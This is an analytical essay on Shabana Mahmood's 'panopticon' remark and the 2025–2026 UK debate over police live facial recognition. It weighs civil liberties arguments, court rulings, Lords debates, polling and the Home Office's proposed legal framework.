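Mahmood's critics and the government's defenders argued mostly about cameras, tags and databases. Much of this argument was older than the remark. Peers had debated much of it in the House of Lords on 15 January 2026, three days before The Telegraph reported the remark.

### From offenders to everyone

The most common objection was function creep, in which a power spreads beyond its original purpose or target group. Maggie Chapman, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, raised it in the Scottish Greens' *Greens call for Labour's 'panopticon' surveillance state to be rejected*. She called Mahmood's words "absolutely shocking" and argued that a state with such a system would never confine it to "potential or actual criminals". She said other forms of surveillance had already spread in this way, but named none.

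The commentator Sam Ashworth-Hayes made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what future ministers might do. As the pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse summarises it in *From Bentham to Mahmood, The Islamic Imperative for the UK's Panopticon*, a system has to see everyone to pick out anyone, so surveillance of criminals becomes surveillance of the whole population on the day it starts. This is true of a camera van but not of an ankle tag, which tracks only its wearer, and Mahmood most likely had tagged offenders in mind.

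Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, worried more about who would count as a target. Six days before Mahmood spoke to Blair, Carlo wrote in *The sinister rise of facial-recognition Britain* that it was a "short leap" from using the technology on criminals to using it on "enemies or critics of the state". When the government promised to "ramp up" facial recognition, she accused it, according to Big Brother Watch, of turning the country into "an open prison", an image much like Mahmood's panopticon.

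Campaigners also say that watchlists already include people who are not offenders. Matthew Feeney of Big Brother Watch (2026) said that police had put victims and witnesses on them, and Liberty (2026), another civil liberties group, said that police had wrongly listed children. Some of these people may have been listed to help them, since the police also use the cameras to find missing people. But "watchlist" suggests dangerous criminals, and anyone told that the cameras look only for people on a watchlist should know who else can be on it.

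Lord Blencathra, a Conservative, gave the usual reply in the Lords debate of 15 January, which Westminster Brief reproduces. He opposed an amendment to ban live facial recognition at protests until both Houses of Parliament had approved a code of practice. He called the technology a "targeted, intelligence-led tool" for finding people on watchlists, and said someone wanted for a violent or sexual offence should not escape by joining a march. He wanted Parliament to write clear limits into law and create independent oversight, but he thought the ban went too far.

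Blencathra then gave the best evidence so far for the other side. In 2000, as a backbench MP, he heard a minister present the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act as a weapon against terrorists, paedophiles and serious criminals. When he asked which public bodies could use it, he was told there were 32, including an inspectorate responsible for the lion mark on eggs. The list now has 79 entries, but one of them is "every local authority", of which he counted 317. That makes at least 395 bodies, about twelve times as many as in 2000, although not all of them can use every power in the Act. He said one council had used the Act to monitor barking dogs and another to catch somebody feeding pigeons.

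Blencathra wanted to let the police and a few national agencies use facial recognition, but to ban councils and other public bodies from using it until the police had shown that it worked safely. After that, he would allow them to use it only for serious crime. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, instead wanted one set of rules for every public body that enforces the law, including councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. A ban is easier to enforce, but Parliament can lift it, and the rules that JUSTICE wanted would then already be in place.

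The strength of the "targeted" reply depends on how firmly the targeting rules bind the police. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's rules in a case that Carlo brought with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the cameras had misidentified. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists the three situations in which the Met may use live facial recognition: in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present.

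The hotspot rule restricts police less than it appears to. The legal scholar Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the Met divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. The worst quarter in each local command's area count as hotspots. This stops officers from choosing a street arbitrarily, but because the Met ranks the hexagons in each area against one another, a quarter of them will always qualify. If crime halved in every hexagon, the police could still take their vans to the same places.

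The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, calling the question "speculation", according to Page. The policy is the Met's own document, last replaced in September 2024, and is easier to change than an Act of Parliament would be.

The software behind the cameras could also change. Alex Klaushofer, in The Spectator Australia's *Britain is becoming a surveillance state, but no one seems to care* (2026), points to two questions in the government's consultation on facial recognition: whether police should use software that infers criminal intent from body language, and whether they should search for people by their hats and coats. Today's vans check who people are, and using them to judge how people move would bring them much closer to Bentham's inspector. The police could probably make that change with a software update.

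### Suspects in a crowd

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords on 15 January that scanning crowds meant "abandoning the presumption of innocence". Strictly, that presumption is the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt at trial, and a camera in a shopping street does not change it.

Mahmood relied on the same distinction when she defended the national rollout on LBC radio in January. Nation.Cymru's *Home Secretary defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces* (2026) reports that she accepted the technology is not "100% bang-on perfect all the time". But she said that a court would test a match in the same way as a fingerprint or a DNA sample, and that the defence could always challenge it.

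Her answer does not help people who never reach a court. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024 after the software matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on bail. According to the judges' full ruling, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. There was nothing to prosecute, so no prosecutor had to defend the match. Thompson later received a settlement for the part of his claim about the Met's earlier policy.

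During that stop, Thompson had to prove something to the police. Critics usually have this in mind when they invoke the presumption of innocence, and Chapman described it as flipping the burden of proof from the state to the individual. Clement-Jones quoted a former biometrics commissioner who had asked whether British citizens were becoming "suspected until we have proved our identity".

Cameras rarely lead the police to stop the wrong person, going by the Met's own count of false alerts, and officers working from a witness's description also stop the wrong people. A fair comparison would count how many innocent people the police stop for each correct arrest, with and without cameras, but no speaker in the Lords debate offered one.

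The best question of that debate came from Blencathra, who asked what the real difference was between a computer watching a crowd for wanted people and 20 police officers doing so from memory. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who chairs Big Brother Watch, had watched several deployments and replied that the officers would probably find more of the people they wanted by knocking on their doors. He may well have been right, but he didn't answer Blencathra's question.

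An officer might remember a few dozen faces from a briefing, whereas the software can search for thousands at once. The cost of officers also limits how many crowds they can watch. But an officer may remember a passer-by for weeks, while the Met's system is supposed to delete an unmatched face immediately. If it does, the innocent passer-by loses very little. Strasburger had argued earlier in the debate that nobody independent checks whether the police delete these images. An inspector with access to the system could check this fairly cheaply, and the result would make his objection much weaker or much stronger.

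Predicting who will commit crimes raises a harder problem. In May 2025, while Mahmood was justice secretary, a post listed in *Mass Surveillance*, from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, called for a ban on predictive policing. The group said the government was using sensitive data about hundreds of thousands of people to predict who would become a killer. Big Issue asked what the police would do with someone picked out by such a tool, and suggested that they might follow the person around the clock or lock them up "just in case".

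A man accused of a burglary can produce an alibi, but he can't answer a score suggesting that he will kill someone next year in the same way, because the killing hasn't happened. If he goes on to harm nobody, that won't show the score was wrong either, because it gave only a low probability that he would kill.

Putting someone under a curfew because of a risk score alone would punish them for something they have not done, without a charge, a conviction or a hearing. The state already acts on predictions when judges refuse bail to people who seem likely to offend and when the Parole Board keeps dangerous prisoners in prison. But the people in those cases already face a charge or have a conviction, and somebody hears their side before deciding.

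### What offenders give up

An unnamed government source said that offenders forfeit some of their liberty. Chapman disagreed, at least about privacy, saying everyone is entitled to it "regardless of their history or wrongdoings". The law is nearer to her view, although it lets the state monitor offenders far more closely than she might like.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act made part of British law, gives "everyone" the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. It contains no exception for people with convictions, but it allows a public authority to interfere with the right on certain conditions.

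The interference must have a basis in law, and people must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how they will apply. Holgate and Farbey quote the former Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption, who wrote that the scope of a power must not depend on "the will of those who apply it". The interference must also serve one of the aims that Article 8 lists, such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society".

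Courts decide whether a measure is necessary by asking whether it is proportionate, which generally involves four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Does the measure help to achieve it? Would a less intrusive measure achieve it? Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected?

A burglar might have to wear a GPS tag for six months after leaving prison. Preventing burglary is clearly important enough to justify some intrusion, and the tag helps because police can compare his movements with reported break-ins. A curfew tag would be less intrusive but would miss daytime burglaries. The GPS tag reveals where he worships and whom he visits, which is a real loss of privacy, but it lasts six months and he might otherwise have spent them in a cell. A court would probably accept the tag.

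Suppose that the probation service also wants a camera in the burglar's living room. The camera might occasionally show him with stolen goods, but the police could search the flat with a warrant instead, and the camera would also record his partner and children, who have done nothing wrong. It would probably fail on the third question and almost certainly on the fourth. The burglar's conviction makes it easier to justify watching him, but a court still has to weigh each new kind of surveillance.

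Keeping the eyes of the state on someone "at all times", if meant literally, would be very hard to justify for most offenders outside prison. Common Weal goes further and argues that a system of constant visibility makes proportionality "almost impossible" to assess, because it isn't based on suspicion of anyone in particular. That seems too strong, since judges can assess whether a general scheme is proportionate, and the number of people it covers counts against it. Even the Met accepts in its policy that deployments become harder to justify as they affect more people, according to SCC Online.

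Common Weal has a stronger argument about harm that goes unrecorded. If people stay away from a demonstration because of the cameras, the police record no stop and no false alert. Carlo told the court that she avoids some protests and public events for this reason. One campaigner's habits are weak evidence of how other people behave, but a court that counts only wrongful stops will miss this kind of harm.

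Only one writer seems to have openly argued for a national panopticon, and he was not responding to Mahmood. In the student essay mentioned earlier, Birse proposes extending surveillance into private homes, where it could catch people abusing their partners and children. He suggests that the Human Rights Act would permit this under its exceptions for public safety and the prevention of crime. But these exceptions only list acceptable aims, and the scheme would still have to pass the other tests. Birse concedes that "much less invasive means", such as tackling poverty, could arguably address the same problems, which suggests that the scheme would fail on the third question.

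Thompson and Carlo argued in the High Court only that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on that ground in 2020. In 2026 the High Court found that the Met had fixed the problem, because its policy set out who could be on a watchlist and where the vans could go, and senior officers had to authorise each deployment. The court did not decide whether scanning crowds is proportionate, because nobody had asked it to.

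The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of the technology. Page thinks the claimants also missed an opportunity on discrimination, since they barely argued that the police would send the vans disproportionately to areas with large ethnic minority communities. Thompson intends to appeal. The ruling makes it easier for the government to expand facial recognition, but it establishes only that the Met's rules are adequate. A different claimant could still argue that scanning thousands of people to find one shoplifter is disproportionate.

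### Whether it would work

Chris Bayliss, an energy consultant, wrote in UnHerd that Mahmood would never get her panopticon. He predicted "more police reports with em dashes", which many readers associate with AI writing. He thought that ministers mention AI to sound up to date, and that few people in British policymaking understand computers well enough to know what they are promising.

He also asked what the state would do with all the people it caught, when it was trying to restrict jury trials because the courts were too busy. Suppose that burglars commit 1,000 burglaries a month, the police solve 50 and the courts can deal with 60. If AI helps the police to solve 150, the courts can still deal with only 60, so a burglar's chance of prompt punishment rises from 5 per cent to 6, and 90 cases a month join the queue. Better evidence might persuade more defendants to plead guilty, which would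 save court time, but a government that buys cameras without expanding the courts may still be disappointed.

Mahmood replied to such doubts that "this technology is what is working", citing 1,700 arrests by the Met alone. The figure shows that the cameras do find people, but it does not address Bayliss's point about the courts, since an arrest only adds another case to the queue.

Bayliss's historical evidence is weaker. His main example is care.data, a scheme launched in 2014 to share patients' medical records, which the government later scrapped. He complains that the state put family doctors' records into one database "unilaterally", which is a reason to distrust governments with data but little evidence about whether the software could have done the job.

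Bayliss's more serious worry is that officials will treat AI as "a kind of oracle" and stop using their own judgement. He cites Greater Manchester Police, whose officers are trialling assistants that give them "instant access to criminal law" at crime scenes. But an officer who looks up the law may well do better than one who half remembers it, provided the assistant shows the actual text and the officer reads it. The West Midlands affair, in which a police force accepted an invented football match as real, illustrates his worry much better than any example he gives.

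Critics sometimes complain that the technology is both terrifyingly powerful and useless. Strasburger, for example, described it in the same speech as highly intrusive mass surveillance and as 20 officers chatting beside a van. The two complaints are compatible, because a camera that finds nobody has still scanned everyone who walked past, as happened in the failed trial on London's railways. Poor performance also strengthens the legal case against the camera, since a measure that does not help to prevent crime fails the second question of the proportionality test.

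### The remark as a clue to how ministers think

Some critics objected mainly to Mahmood's choice of comparison rather than to any particular tool. Common Weal argued that politicians reveal themselves through the metaphors they use when they feel able to speak freely, and that surveillance "becomes thinkable" before it becomes law. The Critic described the remark as "saying the quiet part loudly". Klaushofer called it a "telling admission" that supported her suspicion that the government wanted all public space under continuous surveillance.

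These writers agree about little else. Common Weal, on the left, complains that Labour relies on "surveillance rather than solidarity" and worries about the Tony Blair Institute's links with Oracle. The Critic wants the next government to slash the size of the state. *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* takes the remark as proof that Britain's rulers have lost their legitimacy and can govern only through fear. Each finds that the remark confirms what they already believed, so their objections probably depend more on those beliefs than on the remark itself.

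The last of these arguments, the essay's claim that confident governments don't need surveillance, is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Pitt's government took up Bentham's scheme in the 1790s, and the Met has been trying out facial recognition since 2016, under ministers of both main parties. Surveillance seems to spread whenever it becomes cheap enough, whether or not a government is popular.

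Mahmood's considered statements are better evidence of her outlook than a comparison she made at a party. She told LBC that there is "no true liberty if you are unsafe in your own country", and gave the example of someone too afraid of crime to leave the house. Wheeler reports in *Mahmood defends rollout of facial recognition to all police forces* that she told the BBC she made "no apology" for the rollout and rejected the suggestion that it contributed to a "Big Brother" society. She said the cameras would let people "go about their daily business in safety".

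Mahmood's best reply to the civil liberties case as a whole is that criminals take away freedom too. A woman who stops going out after dark because a man has threatened her has lost more freedom than a shopper whose face a computer checks for a fraction of a second, and the police may be able to give it back to her by finding the man.

But Mahmood's formula, that nobody is free until they are safe, sets no obvious limit on surveillance. It implies that any surveillance that reduces crime adds to freedom, with nothing to weigh against it. William Whitelaw, Margaret Thatcher's home secretary, told the Commons that order could come "at too high a price in terms of freedom", a trade-off that Mahmood's formula leaves out. ConservativeHome's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties* (2026) quotes him in criticising his successors in the party.

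Common Weal also argues that the state is comfortable watching citizens but uncomfortable when citizens film police officers or trace political donations. Bentham wanted visitors to watch the staff as well as the prisoners in his panopticon.

### Religious responses

The religious press seems to have largely ignored the remark, although a government that wants to see everything is a fairly natural subject for it. The few responses from religious groups and writers were mostly political.

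CAGE, a Muslim advocacy group, used the remark to attack a scheme for reporting extremism that it said targeted universities and Muslim charities. CAGE's *Shabana's panopticon* argues that Prevent, the government's programme for spotting people at risk of becoming terrorists, already makes professionals monitor what those around them think. The new scheme would recruit the public as well, and CAGE compared it to East Germany's secret police, which had more than 91,000 full-time staff by 1989. The watchers would be neighbours and colleagues, and the scheme could work without AI.

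Nuntiatoria's *Watching the Watchers* (2026), apparently from a traditionalist Catholic website, opposed facial recognition in the name of "ordered liberty" and warned that China became a surveillance state "one camera at a time". Its argument was not specifically religious. Prophecy Update (2026), a Christian blog about the end times, carried the quotation with a warning that the state would spy on everyone to find criminals. The post is mainly evidence of how far the quotation had spread in eight days.

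A more distinctly religious objection is that a state that wants to watch people at all times is claiming a power that belongs to God. Many believers think that God sees everything they do. They can accept this, and even find it comforting, because they also believe that God knows why people act as they do, never mistakes one person for another, and forgives. Officials, on this view, lack these qualities and have careers and budgets to protect.

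Nobody seems to have published this argument in response to Mahmood, but Christians have applied it elsewhere. An article about Beijing in Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, said that Christians may trust God to watch over them kindly, but have good reason to hesitate before giving other people the same all-seeing power.

Christians also disagree about whether God watches people in this way. Angela Tilby wrote in Church Times (2019) that the idea of God as a "heavenly spy camera" is a horrible rebuke to people's wish to run their own lives, and suggested that they might need it for that very reason. She would have had some sympathy with Bentham's belief that people behave better when they think someone can see them. But she was writing about God, and it does not follow that a home secretary should watch people in the same way.

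In *To Christian people*, the theologian Eric Stoddart rejects the picture of God as a ruler looking down on his kingdom. He argues that Christians have long used it to control children and adults by reminding them that God sees everything. He starts instead from the crucifixion and from Jesus as a man whom the authorities kept under surveillance. A Christian who took that approach would probably first ask how the system treats the people on the watchlist.

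### Attacks on Mahmood's Islam

Other writers blamed the panopticon on Mahmood's religion. The title of amuse's article attributes it to an "Islamic imperative", and amuse introduces her as Britain's "first female Islamic Home Secretary". But amuse cites no Islamic scripture, scholar or teaching in support. The article traces the idea from Bentham to Foucault and George Orwell. Islam is part of the argument only where amuse discusses immigration, claiming that migrants from Muslim countries cannot integrate and that the state needs surveillance to contain the resulting disorder.

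The article offers no evidence for these claims about migrants. Even if they were true, they would explain why any government might want more surveillance, whatever its home secretary's religion. The supposed Islamic imperative therefore has nothing to do with Mahmood's beliefs.

Mahmood's words suggest a secular source, because she named Bentham. He rejected the idea of natural rights and based his case for the panopticon on costs, incentives and the behaviour of prisoners, which people of any religion or none can follow.

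Eastern Eye reported that Mahmood spoke to Blair that evening about being accountable to God. She was describing a duty she feels herself, and a fairly demanding one for a person in power. No published account reports her connecting her faith with surveillance.

She has also been open about her religion when it has shaped her position. During the debate on assisted dying in 2024, she told The Times that as a Muslim she had an "unshakeable belief in the sanctity and the value of human life", and that death was not "a service that the state should be offering". In this, the one case where she said that Islam guided her, she wanted the state to do less. Malik (2024), who quotes her in *The place of faith in a secular society*, argues that believers of every religion tend to read their scriptures to fit moral views they already hold. If he is right, nobody could infer Mahmood's policing policy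 from her religion.

The history of facial recognition also counts against the theory. The Met first tried it nine years before Mahmood became home secretary. In March 2023 Chris Philp, then the Conservative policing minister, met a company that sells the technology to shops. Home Office officials then agreed to write to the privacy regulator about its benefits, according to The Spectator Australia. By August 2026 Philp was shadow home secretary. He largely agreed with Mahmood about the technology and wanted to force the police to run suspects' pictures through facial recognition databases.

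### The case for the cameras

Politicians and police chiefs defended the tools, usually by pointing to the people the police had caught, but no prominent one seems to have defended the panopticon comparison. The Home Office opens its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) with the Met's arrests over the previous year for offences including rape and domestic abuse. Blencathra told the Lords that finding such people quickly was "how we protect victims". Clarke reported for LBC that, after the High Court's ruling, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, denied that his force had expanded the technology too quickly.

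Arrests for rape are a good reason to use the cameras to find suspected rapists, but a weaker reason to use them to find shoplifters. A government that defends the cameras by citing these arrests could limit watchlists to serious offences and lose little of the benefit it advertises. The limit would also address part of the worry about function creep.

A Home Office minister offered a broader defence in 2026, saying that law-abiding people had "nothing to fear". The Guardian (2026) objected in an editorial that this argument casts anyone with doubts as a pessimist or perhaps a criminal. Chapman had already rejected the idea in January, arguing that wanting privacy is different from having something to hide. Thompson's case is a simpler answer, because he was a law-abiding man on his way through London when officers threatened to arrest him.

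Some people take a position between the enthusiasts and those who want a ban: they would keep the technology under tighter rules. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argued in his response to the consultation for proportionate regulation rather than a complete ban in public places or a pause. In his speech, Blencathra also wanted to combine the cameras with a statutory code and an independent overseer.

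Campaigners complained that the government had not really consulted the public on whether the police should use these technologies at all. Liberty's response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, welcomed the prospect of a strong new oversight body but regretted that this question had not been asked. Klaushofer noted the same omission and pointed out that the Home Office wanted a legal framework that would give the police confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale".

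The complaint was harder to dismiss because Mahmood announced the extra vans on 26 January 2026, while the consultation was still open. It closed on 12 February. Liberty accused her of undermining her own consultation, and Big Brother Watch asked her to stop using live facial recognition until both the consultation and Thompson's case had finished. The government replied that forces would follow the standards the Met already used. This was a reasonable stopgap for a few dozen vans, but the Met had written those standards itself, and the consultation was supposed to seek views on whether they were good enough.

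## The politics of the remark and what happened to the reforms

When Mahmood made the panopticon remark on 10 December 2025, Labour politicians and journalists were already discussing who might replace Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Blair had grown frustrated with him.

Rentoul wrote that Blair considered Starmer incapable of rescuing the government, and that the evening felt like Blair "anointing a successor", though he conceded that Blair had endorsed nobody explicitly. Eaton wrote that it "wasn't an anointment", only a sign that Mahmood had caught Blair's eye. Eaton's account is probably more reliable, because Rentoul said he admired Mahmood.

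Blair could not have made Mahmood leader anyway, because Labour's members have the final say. Eaton reported that talk of her as a future leader had faded as her ratings among members fell, and Rentoul thought the guests were wondering whether those members would ever vote for her. A candidate courting them would have had little reason to praise the panopticon, so the remark looks more like candour in front of a sympathetic audience than part of a leadership campaign.

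Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and kept Mahmood as Home Secretary, so if the remark harmed her within the party, the harm was not enough to lose her the job.

### The institute and digital ID

In 2006, Blair's government passed a law to introduce identity cards, but the coalition that took office in 2010 scrapped them. The Tony Blair Institute has since campaigned for a digital version.

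Digital ID matters to the argument about a panopticon because a facial recognition camera can identify only people whose photographs the police have. A national scheme could give the state a recent photograph of nearly every adult. If the police could search those photographs, they could identify almost anyone in a crowd. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) warns that digital ID could create "population-wide biometrically linked databases". Lord Katz told the Lords in January that the government would not use digital ID for mass surveillance.

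Starmer announced a compulsory digital ID scheme on 26 September 2025, according to press coverage collected by Big Brother Watch. The scheme was still meant to be compulsory when Blair's guests heard the panopticon remark, but ministers had just dropped the compulsion when The Telegraph published the remark on 18 January 2026. Campaigners who had won that concession were already suspicious of the government's intentions, which helps to explain why Baroness Fox brought up the remark in a debate about digital ID.

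Big Brother Watch also pointed to an illustration in the institute's digital ID proposal that it said showed a "community impact score". Such a score would go well beyond proving someone's identity, but the illustration appeared in a policy institute's proposal, not a government plan.

The institute's influence is hard to judge. Ministers have twice quoted its staff's praise in official announcements about AI, which shows that the two were close but not who persuaded whom. Critics point to the donations from Larry Ellison of Oracle. Blair wanted identity cards a decade before he founded the institute, so its donors cannot have given him the idea, but their money does pay for many more people to promote it.

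### Who lined up where

Opposition to the cameras crossed party lines. On the left, the Morning Star's *Live facial recognition tech to be rolled out across Britain* reported that MPs, unions and campaigners had voiced fears for civil liberties when Mahmood published her white paper in January 2026. The Scottish Greens, Common Weal and CAGE attacked the panopticon remark itself, as did libertarian and conservative writers.

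Some of the fiercest early criticism came from Scotland, although it has its own police force and Mahmood's police reforms apply only to England and Wales. Scotland was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026, so her opponents there could use the remark as a convenient example of what they saw as wrong with government from London. They also had a practical reason to worry, because days after the party The National reported that Scottish police were considering facial recognition too.

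Labour was divided as well. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the government to rule out a panopticon. Several London councils then under Labour control, including Haringey, Newham and Islington, passed symbolic motions against police facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch. But Labour-run Hammersmith and Fulham approved live cameras at ten locations and plans to make another 500 CCTV cameras searchable by face, according to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*.

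The main groups wanted the following.

| Group | What they wanted for live facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Big Brother Watch | A ban, or at the very least the European Union's restrictions |
| Liberty | A pause until new laws are in place, then use only for serious crime, threats to safety and missing or trafficked people |
| Liberal Democrat peers | No use at protests without a code approved by Parliament, and a judge's permission elsewhere |
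| Conservative front bench | No new restrictions before the government had finished consulting |
| Government | More cameras now and a new law later |

The European Union's AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except in strictly defined cases. Adopting the same rule would be a large change for Britain, where forces rely on general policing powers and on data protection, human rights and equality laws that Parliament wrote without this technology in mind.

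The government had little to fear in Parliament because the Conservatives, the largest opposition party, did not want to stop the cameras. Some Conservatives objected, including David Davis and Baroness Lawlor.

### What the public thinks

Most people seem to support police use of facial recognition in general. According to POST, 64 per cent supported it and 11 per cent opposed it in Home Office research from 2025, and King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found similar results. The Home Office's survey of public attitudes, apparently the same research, covered a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the lead.

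Support appears to be weaker for cameras in the street. Liberty cites a Deltapoll survey from July 2026 in which more people opposed than supported scanning faces in high streets and town centres when there was no imminent threat. In the same poll, 41 per cent thought the police should use facial recognition only once laws were in place. Liberty does not give the exact questions or the sample size, and as a campaign group it has as much reason as a ministry to publicise favourable results.

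The two surveys may both be right. "Facial recognition in policing" includes comparing a murder suspect's picture with custody photographs, which someone could easily support while disliking a camera van outside the supermarket. People can also support the cameras but want a law passed first. A minister who cites the 64 per cent as approval for scanning shoppers is therefore overstating the result.

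In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Nearly a third of the public were uncomfortable with police use of live facial recognition, he said, and up to 38 per cent of young Londoners said they would stay away from protests or public events where police used it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces his speech. The second figure is better evidence that the technology discourages protest, but it measures what people expect to do, and some would probably turn up anyway, particularly if they cared about the cause.

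These surveys asked about cameras and photographs, so they are a poor guide to public opinion on tracking offenders outside prison. Mahmood most likely had that kind of tracking in mind, and it would probably be more popular.

### A consultation that began before the remark

The government was planning a facial recognition law well before Mahmood spoke to Blair. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which proposed a "durable legal framework", is dated 30 October 2025, six weeks before the party. Ministers opened the public consultation on 4 December. In the statement announcing it, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), the government said it had spent the past year listening to all sides.

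Computer Weekly asked the Home Office why it now thought a specific law was necessary. A spokesperson denied that the department had changed its mind and pointed to a parliamentary debate in November 2024, in which the then policing minister, Diana Johnson, had discussed reviewing facial recognition. The spokesperson was a little generous to the department, since discussing a review is much less than promising a law, but the debate does put the start of the process more than a year before the remark.

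Both supporters and opponents of the cameras wanted clearer rules. The *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, agreed that the existing rules gave the police too little confidence to use the technology and the public too little confidence that the police used it responsibly. Even people who do not find the cameras sinister have a practical reason to want legislation, because an officer who is unsure what the law allows may avoid a useful tool or use it badly.

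Police forces went ahead with the cameras before the consultation ended. The BBC reported a trial at a London railway station on 11 February 2026, the day before the consultation closed. Computer Weekly noted that the decision to use the cameras at major transport hubs also came while the Home Office was still collecting views. Big Brother Watch reported widespread concern that the expansion was a "fait accompli".

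The Home Office had promised to respond by 7 May, 12 weeks after the closing date, but took almost 38 weeks. In June, digital rights groups sent it a joint letter listing what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

### The Lords and the courts

On 9 March 2026 the House of Lords returned to the proposal, debated in January, to ban live facial recognition at protests until Parliament had approved a code of practice. Amendment 374 to the Crime and Policing Bill, from the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey, covered protests on which the police had imposed conditions. She argued that people at a peaceful protest could not know whether the police had put them on a watchlist because they were dangerous or because of their views.

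Doocey gave two examples of facial recognition going wrong. In the first, software wrongly matched an innocent man to CCTV footage, and police arrested him at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes and held him for nearly ten hours. In the second, supermarket staff misinterpreted an alert and threw a man out of the shop. Both cases are serious, but neither involved a live police camera or a protest, so her amendment would not have prevented them. They better support the broader law the government was considering.

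Lord Pannick, a barrister and crossbench peer, made a stronger legal point. He feared that letting officers use the cameras at their own discretion, without a statutory code, might fail the human rights test that interference with privacy must have a basis in law, even if the officers behaved sensibly.

Clement-Jones had also tabled Amendment 430, which would have allowed live facial recognition only for investigating serious crime, and only after a judge had approved the scope and duration of each use, much as with a search warrant. This would have ended most existing deployments, in which police look for hundreds or thousands of people wanted for offences of very different seriousness.

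Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, replied that Doocey's amendment could restrict the police when they needed to act quickly. The minister, Lord Hanson, accepted that the technology needed a legal framework, but did not want to pre-empt the consultation. He promised a response "by the summer" and said that the system instantly deleted the face of anyone who did not match.

Doocey was not reassured. She recalled visiting London's police stations as a new member of the authority that used to oversee the Met. Officers were supposed to keep samples in a fridge at a set temperature and destroy them after a set number of days, but in almost 60 per cent of the stations she visited, they had done neither. She asked for a way to check that the police deleted the images. She then withdrew Amendment 374 without a vote, as Westminster Brief records.

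The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but facial recognition still had no dedicated law. In mid-May, about two months after the debate, the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras at the "Unite the Kingdom" protest. Statewatch called this the first use at a protest, though it seems to have been the first only in London. South Wales Police had used the technology at a demonstration years earlier, which led to the case they lost in 2020. If Doocey's amendment had passed, the Met would have needed an approved code to use the cameras at any London march on which it had imposed conditions.

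The courts did not force the government to act either. The High Court heard Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's challenge to the Met in late January, within days of Mahmood's white paper. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, intervened to argue that the force's use of the cameras was incompatible with human rights. In April the judges ruled for the Met, which largely answered Pannick's worry about discretion, at least for London. Forces elsewhere write their own policies, so he may still be right about some of them.

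### The promised law

The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026. By then Burnham had been prime minister for nearly four months, but the plan was much the same as the one ministers had described under Starmer. Mahmood called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching, a comparison the government had also made when it opened the consultation.

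The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law specific to the technology, a legal code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and monitor the police. If a force persistently broke the rules, the watchdog could ask a court to ban it from using the technology.

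The watchdog is the most important of the reforms because it could finally settle whether the police delete unmatched faces. Its effectiveness depends heavily on details that ministers had yet to give, such as who would appoint its head and how many inspectors it would have.

The limit on where police can use the cameras looks weak. Under the new law, officers could use them only when they believed that wanted people "could be present in an area". Liberty says Oxford Street gets about 500,000 visitors a day. If one visitor in 100,000 was on a watchlist, about five wanted people would pass the cameras daily, so the police could meet the condition there every day. A rule about how serious the offences must be would restrict the police much more.

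The policing minister, Sarah Jones, hinted at such a rule. According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*, she said that if she had an unpaid parking fine, she "would not expect this technology to be used for that". Few people would disagree with her about parking fines, but offences like shoplifting are harder cases, and the Met already uses the cameras to help arrest people for them.

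The law may also make surveillance easier. In its formal response, the Home Office says the framework will cover "other public bodies" besides the police and support the adoption of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". With a clear legal power, officials can openly and routinely use technologies they might otherwise hesitate to use. The law could therefore satisfy some of the critics' demands and also lead to many more cameras.

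The Home Office supported its case with figures from Croydon. During the trial of fixed cameras there, overall crime fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. It is unclear whether the cameras caused these falls, because crime can fall in one area for many reasons and the Home Office did not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

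It also quoted several supporters. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, called live facial recognition "a massive step forward for law enforcement", as long as an officer made the final decision and the law contained proper safeguards. Dal Babu, a former Met chief superintendent, welcomed the attention to public confidence. Liberty complained that the government had given little detail and repeated its call for a pause.

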